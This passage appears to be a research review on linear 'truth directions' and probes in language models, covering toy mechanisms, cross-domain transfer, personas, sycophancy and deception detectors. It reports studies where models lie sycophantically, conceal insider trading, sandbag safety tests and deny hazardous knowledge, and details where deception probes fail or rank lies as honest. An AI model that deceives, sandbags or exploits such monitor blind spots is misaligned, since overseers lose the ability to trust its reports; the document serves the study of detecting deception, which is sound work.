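In words, "France" subtracts its own input entry and adds the output entry for its stored answer, Paris. "Paris" does the reverse, adding the input entry for the subject it belongs to and subtracting its own output entry. With every strength set to 1, the contributions add up as follows:

| Entry | After "France, Paris" | After "France, Lima" |
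|---|---|---|
| Input: France | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Input: Peru | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Paris | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Output: Lima | 0 | −1 |

When the attribute matches the stored answer, their entries cancel. Otherwise, four entries remain, each halved by averaging over two tokens. The activation also contains a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position in the sequence, so its length is √2 after a true pair and √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3 after a false one. Normalization divides every entry by that length, so the position entry becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can separate the two using only this entry, with a cut-off of 0.64. The same probe works for every subject because the calculation is the same for every fact.

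Without normalization, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones at the first attribute. Before normalization, each activation is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute, so the activations for "France, Paris" and "Peru, Lima" have the same total as those for "France, Lima" and "Peru, Paris". The linear scores of the two true pairs therefore have the same total as those of the two false pairs, so both true pairs cannot be above a cut-off while both false pairs are below it.

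Ravfogel and colleagues prove this result, and that normalization makes the separation possible whenever W has the structure above. In a second theorem, they show how the model benefits. After "France, Paris, Japan", Tokyo scores higher than every alternative. After "France, Lima, Japan", Paris ties with Tokyo because the entry for Paris is not cancelled, so the model is less confident in the stored answer. In a third theorem, they show that training can produce this structure. In a version of the model without position information, three gradient steps produce it, apart from errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows.

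### Memorising first, encoding truth later

The researchers then trained every part of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 1, even in random sequences, where such confidence increases the loss. At about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe abruptly became able to separate true from random sequences. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability when the first pair was false.

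The mechanism predicts this order, since the model must have a stored answer before it can compare anything with it. Raising the truth rate delayed the second phase, but the phase still occurred at a rate of 0.999. When trained only on true sequences, the fully trainable model never developed the signal, because it learned to ignore the first pair.

Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same two phases on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, and the toy data also contain only one. So these experiments explain why facts about France and Peru share a direction, but they don't show that facts about capitals and facts about birthplaces would share one. If false claims of different kinds cluster in the same texts, a common signal would help prediction more than separate ones. Ravfogel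 and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Checks in pretrained models

In Llama 3 8B (2024), replacing two true sentences with two false ones before a statement about the language someone speaks made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Adding a truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise the probability again. These results support the hypothesis better than the document figures do, because they suggest that the model learned from ordinary text to expect false statements to appear together.

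They also examined saved checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The probe had to tell whether the surrounding statements were true or false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

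The phases overlap in Pythia, perhaps because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. More importantly, the researchers found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. Real models may still form truth directions because falsehoods cluster, but Pythia apparently doesn't compute its truth direction the way the toy model does.

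Later work on small models fits the broader idea that a truth signal depends on stored facts. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts that the model could reproduce. The AUROC was 0.792 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only 32% of a sample of the facts. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Across 14 models, at the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more to the direction than the feed-forward network did. A comparison between subject and attribute would also have to use attention, because the two are at different tokens and the feed-forward network processes each token separately.

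### When the falsehoods are consistent

Random errors are easier to recognise than most real misconceptions, which people repeat in the same form. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the two by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the correct solution's share of the probability the model gave to all the solutions the data generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

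A model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% against random errors, but 48.8% against a single false rule applied throughout. Smaller models also showed no preference for the truth against that rule. The correct solution did beat one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, so consistency isn't the only factor. Krestnikov had expected models to prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but the experiments designed to isolate that cause did not.

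The study measured outputs, not truth directions, but it shows a limit of the toy model, in which the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. If a myth appeared more often than its correction, the toy model would store the myth as the answer, compare the correction against it, and mark the correction as false.

### Facts, intentions and the model's own reasoning

If a model is instructed to lie and writes that the capital of France is Lima, comparing that claim with stored facts could reveal the mismatch. The same comparison could work for a lie about chemistry or history, which gives some reason to expect factual lies to share a signal.

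This explanation gives no reason to expect a signal for the intent to deceive. A random generator produces the false sequences in the toy data, so none comes from a speaker who knows the right answer and conceals it. The hidden bit describes the text, so it would have the same value for a lie and an honest mistake.

The mechanism also doesn't cover lies about the model's own reasoning or goals. When a model says that a hint in the prompt did not affect its answer, it has no memorised fact to check this against and would need some record of its own computation. Similarly, checking "all the tests passed" requires information from the conversation rather than facts learned in training, and the toy model has no circuit for making that comparison. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that truth probes work across most kinds of fact but fail on sycophantic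 lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer another account in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that models group the sources in their training text into personas. Truthful sources tend to resemble one another, perhaps in their formality or in the other facts they state. A model can infer from a prompt which kind of source it is imitating, then answer accordingly. Ravfogel and colleagues present co-occurrence as a simple way to quantify this idea, but their toy model needs only a first claim to check, without any clue from style.

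Joshi and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully before Alpaca had written anything. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not help. But on a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised Alpaca's score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may come from habits specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

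A second experiment tested whether a model generalises truthfulness only when truthful sources have something in common. The researchers trained small transformers on sums written by several invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one dataset, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators. The model reliably extended a truthful agent's behaviour to an operator it had never seen that agent use only when it was trained on the first dataset. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent was writing, which suggests that the model computed both and then output the one that suited the agent.

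That result matters for honesty training because, if a model already represents the true answer, training may only need to change which answer it chooses, and a change of persona could affect that choice on many subjects. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to present-day assistants. They argue that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, each post-training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the response it contains. Training on honest answers about one subject could therefore make the Assistant more honest about others, including its own goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

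A model can adopt a persona without changing its truth direction. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Darwin, then probed its response to false claims the characters would have believed. The model adopted the character's identity in 98% of tests, but the training raised the claims' scores by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.12. Honesty training that works by changing the Assistant's character might likewise make a model more honest while leaving its truth direction almost unchanged.

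## One truth direction or many

For honesty training to reach unseen lies through a shared direction, different kinds of lies must have a direction in common. Researchers look for one by training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. A high score on the second kind means that the two share at least some linear signal. A low score could mean that the model represents truth separately in the two cases, but it could also mean that the probe learned a quirk of its training data, that the researchers read the wrong layer or token, or that the model hasn't learned the relevant facts.

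### From simple facts to exam questions

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts also work on quite different material. They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements about six topics, including animals and chemical elements, then tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with:

- pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or"
- exam questions from 57 subjects, and trivia questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer
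- questions about a passage in the prompt, and summaries of an article

The probes did better than chance on "and" and "or" statements for all six topics, although "or" was harder for three of them. They generally scored higher on the exam questions than probes trained on such questions. When five sample questions came first, giving three of them wrong answers made almost no difference to the results, so the probes seem to have measured the truth of the final answer rather than the general reliability of the text.

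The trivia test gives a better idea of the probes' practical value. The model's sampled answers were right 55.29% of the time. One of the probes classified 80.26% of all the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were right. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which makes it useful as a filter but leaves most of the errors in place.

### Probes that fail on other tasks

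Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and another language model marked the answers. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict from the last layer whether Qwen's answer was right, then tested it on the other six.

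Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets, but those for biology and mathematics were isolated. The researchers compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Most pairs of datasets had a similarity below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the general-knowledge datasets, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, those with higher similarity tended to show better transfer (correlation 0.59).

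They also trained sparse probes, adding a penalty that sets most of a direction's 3,584 entries to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of their nonzero entries. This is fairly weak evidence of separate signals, because when several entries carry the same information, the penalty may keep only one, and two probes can easily keep different ones.

A stronger test used six tasks for training and the seventh for testing. Performance dropped substantially on every task. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions and a larger classifier built from 16 small neural networks both did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. Changing the cut-off did not really solve the problem either. On unseen tasks, ordinary probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones, while the most cautious method accepted 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of right ones.

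The probes do fail to transfer, but "orthogonal" overstates how different their directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Most of the probes could therefore be far more similar to each other than random directions are.

The choice of labels also matters. Azizian and colleagues labelled whether the model's own answers were correct, while Bao and colleagues mostly used statements written by other people. A model's wrong answer to a biology question is often a mistake rather than a lie, and its activations then need not represent the answer as false. A probe for such mistakes has to detect signs of uncertainty or poor recall. Those signs could well differ between biology and arithmetic, even if the model represents statements it can identify as false in the same way for both.

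Some failures may also come from shortcuts in the training data. Wrong answers might be longer than right ones in one dataset and shorter in another. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer a model had given. The probe had to predict whether the added word matched the answer's correctness. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the length of an answer nor the word alone was any help. These are the AUROCs for non-linear probes on Gemma 2 2B, all trained on TriviaQA:

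| Test data | Ordinary right/wrong labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |

Balancing slightly reduced the score on familiar data and raised it on new data. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it improved transfer in five of six cases. But the ordinary probes read a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

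Non-linear probes also transferred better than linear ones in five of the six cases, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their experimental design may exaggerate how much it misses. If an activation stored the answer's correctness as one number and the added word as another, a non-linear probe could compare the two, but a linear probe would succeed only if the model had already computed the comparison.

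### Layer, difficulty and wording

Even for one topic, the truth direction depends on where and how researchers measure it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on nine tasks, six about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic. They repeated the tests on three other models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

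From layer 4 on, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified new statements of that form almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, it almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to zero. From the middle layers on, it classified both forms correctly. Bürger and colleagues explain the effect of negation with two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses under "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's computation rather than a fixed property of truth.

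The truth of arithmetic statements became readable at later layers than the truth of simple facts, but the two then had a lot in common. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and paired city statements. This is hard to reconcile with each task having a completely separate truth direction.

Probes transferred poorly to harder problems. They classified statements such as "exactly 2 of these cities are in France" as true or false almost perfectly when the list had two cities, since the model could check each city without counting. Performance fell once the list had three cities. With five, a probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57. Similarly, a probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

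Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could solve these problems. If it couldn't tell whether a three-step sum was right, it had no belief to contradict, and the probe's failure is little evidence about lying. The five-city result is more informative because the score of 0.82 shows that the activations held a usable signal, which the two-city probe mostly missed. Harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed as well as difficulty.

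The wording of the prompt also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in many layers. With the question alone, the directions stayed close to the originals. This may be because a probe at the end of "Answer:" partly measures the reply the model is about to give. The new directions sometimes transferred better, though. The probe for one-step sums improved from 0.96 to 1.0 on the city statements, and the probe for two-step sums, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96.

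Other format changes harm truth probes less. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain text and applied them to statements in a chat format. The probes' AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B.

A lie is harder to detect from the end of a conversation when other remarks follow it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short scripted chats in which the assistant's last remark was true or false. Probes trained on the bare statements worked well on these chats in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. When the researchers added unrelated small talk after the remark, the same probes worked very poorly. Training probes on the short chats didn't solve the problem.

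Ichmoukhamedov and Martens largely fixed their probes' failure to detect lies told earlier in a conversation by ending every conversation with a fixed phrase that asked the model to consider whether it contained a lie. Asking the model to count letters instead helped less, but still more than adding nothing, so part of the gain came from making every conversation end the same way. The probes read only the final token, so their failure shows that an earlier falsehood was less readable there. It leaves open whether the same direction would have worked at the tokens where the assistant made the false remark. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also subtracted the average activation for each topic and format, which a detector given a single new conversation could not do.

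### Seven kinds of truth and lying

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of this dispute are partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some truth directions that work in nearly every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions. It may fail in other domains because too much of the mixture is specific to the training domain, even if a more general direction exists.

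The researchers built a dataset with five types of truth. They generated most of it with Gemini 3 Pro and removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand.

| Type | Example of a true statement or judgement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", after a description of a wrong action |

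Each type had about 1,200 examples except ethical truth, which had about 4,000 from an existing collection.

They also built two datasets of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction from a user who claimed expert credentials and favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted this as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user on 8.5% of questions.

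The expectation-inverted lying dataset uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell, with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods in this setting, the *true* statements are labelled as lies. The dataset separates what is true from what the user expects, but its labels conflict with the usual meaning of a lie.

The main experiments used logistic regression at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, on activations averaged over the whole response:

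| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among the five truth types, and the pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. Llama therefore represents sycophantic lying clearly enough for a linear probe to detect, but a probe trained only on facts almost entirely misses it.

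The two failures should be interpreted differently. An AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, and reversing every prediction would raise it to 0.72. A probe that had partly learned truth with the labels swapped would likely score this way, so this result doesn't show that the signals are unrelated.

The sycophancy result matters more for honesty training, since assistants often face users with firm opinions. Some sycophantic answers may not be lies, because a claim from a supposed professor could change what the model believes. The model did give in more often when it was less confident of its first answer. Ying and colleagues therefore tried keeping only the questions it had first answered confidently, or only those it had first answered correctly. Factual probes failed in both cases, which makes it less likely that the model had simply changed its mind, though it doesn't rule this out.

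Sycophancy may be more than one thing. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B's activations for five sycophancy datasets. The probes transferred well within each of two groups of datasets but poorly between the groups. The researchers then had the model play sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and blunt ones, such as a critic. Transfer between the groups improved when the probes used only each activation's scores along the three main directions in which these characters differed. This suggests that the groups share something that ordinary probes miss, although each test set had only 22 to 40 examples.

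### Measuring whether two directions agree

Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, while activations vary a lot in some dimensions and hardly at all in others. A probe can have large weights in the quiet dimensions with almost no effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by how the test data vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

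Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each activation entry varies and which entries vary together. If every entry varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

Take two probes with directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and a test set of four activations:

| Activation | Score along a | Score along b |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
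| (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
| (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the directions look almost opposite. Yet with a cut-off of zero, the probes classify all four activations the same way. The first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The Mahalanobis cosine always equals the correlation between the two probes' scores.

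For every pair of domains, Ying and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the probes trained on each and how well the first probe transferred to the second domain. A linear fit using the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine probably did worse because the activations effectively varied in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of what it compares is noise. It was close to zero for most pairs of domains, yet the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

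Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the line is so straight. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the two groups are the same size and their scores have bell-shaped distributions, then:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2), and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

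Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The second formula also assumes that a probe trained on the test domain can separate the groups almost perfectly.

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The relation held in other layers and models and for concepts unrelated to truth, with an R² of at least 0.93 in each case. It was weaker for difference-of-means directions, where R² was 0.79.

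The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Calculating it requires labelled examples from the new domain to train the second probe, and anyone with those examples could test the first probe on them directly. The measure therefore can't be used to predict whether a probe for common lies will catch a rare kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

Probes can transfer extremely well between two kinds of truth even when the ordinary cosine between their directions is near zero, as the definitional and empirical probes show, so a low cosine is weak evidence for separate truth directions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions from school science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 and inferred that the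 models keep these kinds of correctness in independent subspaces. Their transfer results are better evidence for this, because the science direction helped on related school subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured are also better evidence than the cosines.

### Removing directions to find others

One probe can work on every domain without detecting anything the domains share. Suppose truth changes only the first number of an activation for geography and only the second for chemistry. The direction (1, 1) classifies both subjects perfectly, but a probe trained only on geography would learn (1, 0) and be useless for chemistry. Azizian and colleagues saw something similar when they added up seven separately trained probes and got about the same performance as one probe trained on all seven tasks.

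Ying and colleagues tried to separate general from specific directions by erasing them one at a time. To erase a direction v of length 1, they replaced each activation h with:

h − (v · h)v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the score is 3. Subtracting 3v = (1.8, 2.4) from h leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose score along v is zero. A new probe trained on the altered activations must use a different direction.

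The procedure has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, erase its direction and repeat. This gives a series of perpendicular directions that each work across domains.
2. Erase those directions, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, then train probes on one domain at a time.

The first general direction correctly classified between 85% (logical truth) and 100% (an insider-trading scenario) of examples. Each second-stage direction was accurate on its own domain and close to chance on most others. So the activations contain domain-specific truth signals, which ordinary probes had obscured by also detecting the shared ones.

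As with any joint training, the directions found in the first stage could be sums of specific ones. A second experiment gives better evidence of real overlap. Ying and colleagues used a method called LEACE to remove everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, such as empirical truth, and then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes remained perfect on their own type and fell to chance on the erased one. Among the remaining types, some pairs still transferred well, while others failed completely.

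Erasing one type's direction did not ruin the others, as it would have if all types used a single direction. But it did change transfer between the remaining types, so the types do not each have only their own direction. Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, in which directions shared by three to six domains played the largest role.

Nobody has a reliable way to pick out the widely shared directions using data from one domain. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a few components of the activations can account for nearly all the transfer between deception datasets, but that these components can't be identified by how well they separate the classes. More varied training data may help. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that probes trained on more than 40 datasets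 transferred robustly to new tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained on only six datasets when they tested on the seventh.

### The general direction steers badly

For honesty training, the directions that affect the model's answers matter more than the ones that a probe can read. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name:

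difference = log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

Adding a domain-specific truth direction to the model's computation at layer 15 raised the difference in log probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one with the domain-specific directions and about 7% less likely with the general direction.

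The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but increased the wrong answer's probability more. Both effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so these directions reinforced knowledge the model was already using and did not correct its errors.

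Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, training against lies about one subject would change that subject's directions and could leave the others unchanged, even though one probe can monitor them all. The argument that training against common lies reaches rare ones would then fail at its second step, the claim that the model uses the general direction when it lies.

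The experiment is too narrow to establish that. The questions tested factual recall, which favours directions trained on facts, and the general direction also included information about sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. None of the questions gave the model a reason to lie, and the changes were small. A fair test would steer a model while it tells several kinds of lie and check whether the general direction makes it stop.

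### Post-training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods

How much different lies share also depends on training. Ying and colleagues compared three Llama chat models with the base models from which Meta had made them. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested them on sycophantic lying:

| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC in the chat model |
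|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probe directions for sycophancy and factual truth were also more similar in the base models. Post-training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, while leaving it easy to detect with a dedicated probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. If a model's representation of agreeing against its own judgement is far from its representation of falsehood, the model might be less likely to treat flattery as false. They did not test this by changing the geometry and measuring sycophancy.

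The effect is less certain outside the Llama family. In Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, the directions for sycophancy and factual truth moved apart only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. The comparison also treats post-training as one step, so it can't show whether learning to follow instructions, training on human preferences or something else caused the change.

A direction shared across different kinds of falsehood in one version of a model may not be shared in the next. Post-training often rewards answers that people like, and people often like agreement, so it may lead a model to treat agreeable falsehoods differently from others. Honesty training that penalised only factual lies could leave that difference in place, and a developer would need examples of sycophantic lying to find out.

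## Transfer of probes across kinds of lying

The factual probes that missed sycophantic lying were trained on true and false statements, not on lies. Probes trained on actual lies might do better. The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to tell them, so researchers have tested whether probes trained on instructed lies also detect lies that a model tells for other reasons.

### From instructed lies to strategic deception

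Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, started from the same material as Zou and colleagues' honesty direction. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to tell whether a simple fact followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each fact. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe therefore reads the activations before a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" has become true or false, so it has to rely on the model's response to the instruction.

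Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these instruction-pair probes on cases where the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety tests (sandbagging), or played a character with a reason to deceive someone. The AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. They also reported that a probe with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

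Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found that the released code set this cut-off incorrectly. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the cut-off should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the calibration responses and took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, which gave long responses more weight than short ones. With the correct cut-off, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe itself was unchanged, so the correct cut-off must be stricter, and the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

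The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't use a cut-off. A probe trained on one-sentence facts correctly ranked examples of quite different kinds of deception, but when used with a cut-off to detect lies, it missed about a quarter of the role-play lies.

### A wider range of lies

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on more varied lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 responses from four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. In some datasets, the prompt tells the model to deceive. In others, the model hides insider trading, gives wrong answers to hazardous questions, denies knowing the answers to such questions, or keeps a secret it learned in fine-tuning.

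*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction-pair probes had a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of these datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5, even if it ranks lies above honest answers. For example, an instruction-pair probe at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of hazardous knowledge by Llama 3.3 70B, but none of the 139 lies scored above a cut-off chosen to flag 1% of answers to everyday requests.

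Other failures are not just a matter of cut-offs. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the datasets with Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Some of their probes read the response itself. Others read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. These are the AUROCs two-thirds of the way through the network:

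| Kind of lie | Response, trained on other data | Follow-up, trained on other data | Follow-up, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false, as instructed | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying a fine-tuned secret about the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

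A linear probe can detect each kind of lie after training on examples of it. Without those examples, it does no better than chance on some kinds, and on others it scores lies as more honest than honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues interpret the bottom row as a sign that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial in opposite ways.

The wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. Al Zami and colleagues point out that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies do. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUROC is:

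(1 + share of lies with the feature − share of honest answers with it) / 2

Here the AUROC is (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2 = 0.916, without access to the activations. A probe that scored every "I do not know" as honest would have an AUROC of about 0.08, close to the results in the table.

Al Zami and colleagues also trained six probes for Llama, each on a different set of lies and honest answers. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on their own sets and 0.732 on the others, with 6 of the 30 cross-tests below chance. Training on five sets and testing on the sixth gave 0.850, so variety helped but did not produce a dependable detector. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

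Even the insider-trading result depends on details of the set-up. When Al Zami and colleagues trained an instruction-pair probe at layer 40 of the same Llama model, it ranked the benchmark's insider-trading lies below honest answers.

### Matching the detector to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which training choices matter most. They varied the wording of the two instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

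They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard "honest person" and "deceptive person" instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 for each dataset | 0.797 |

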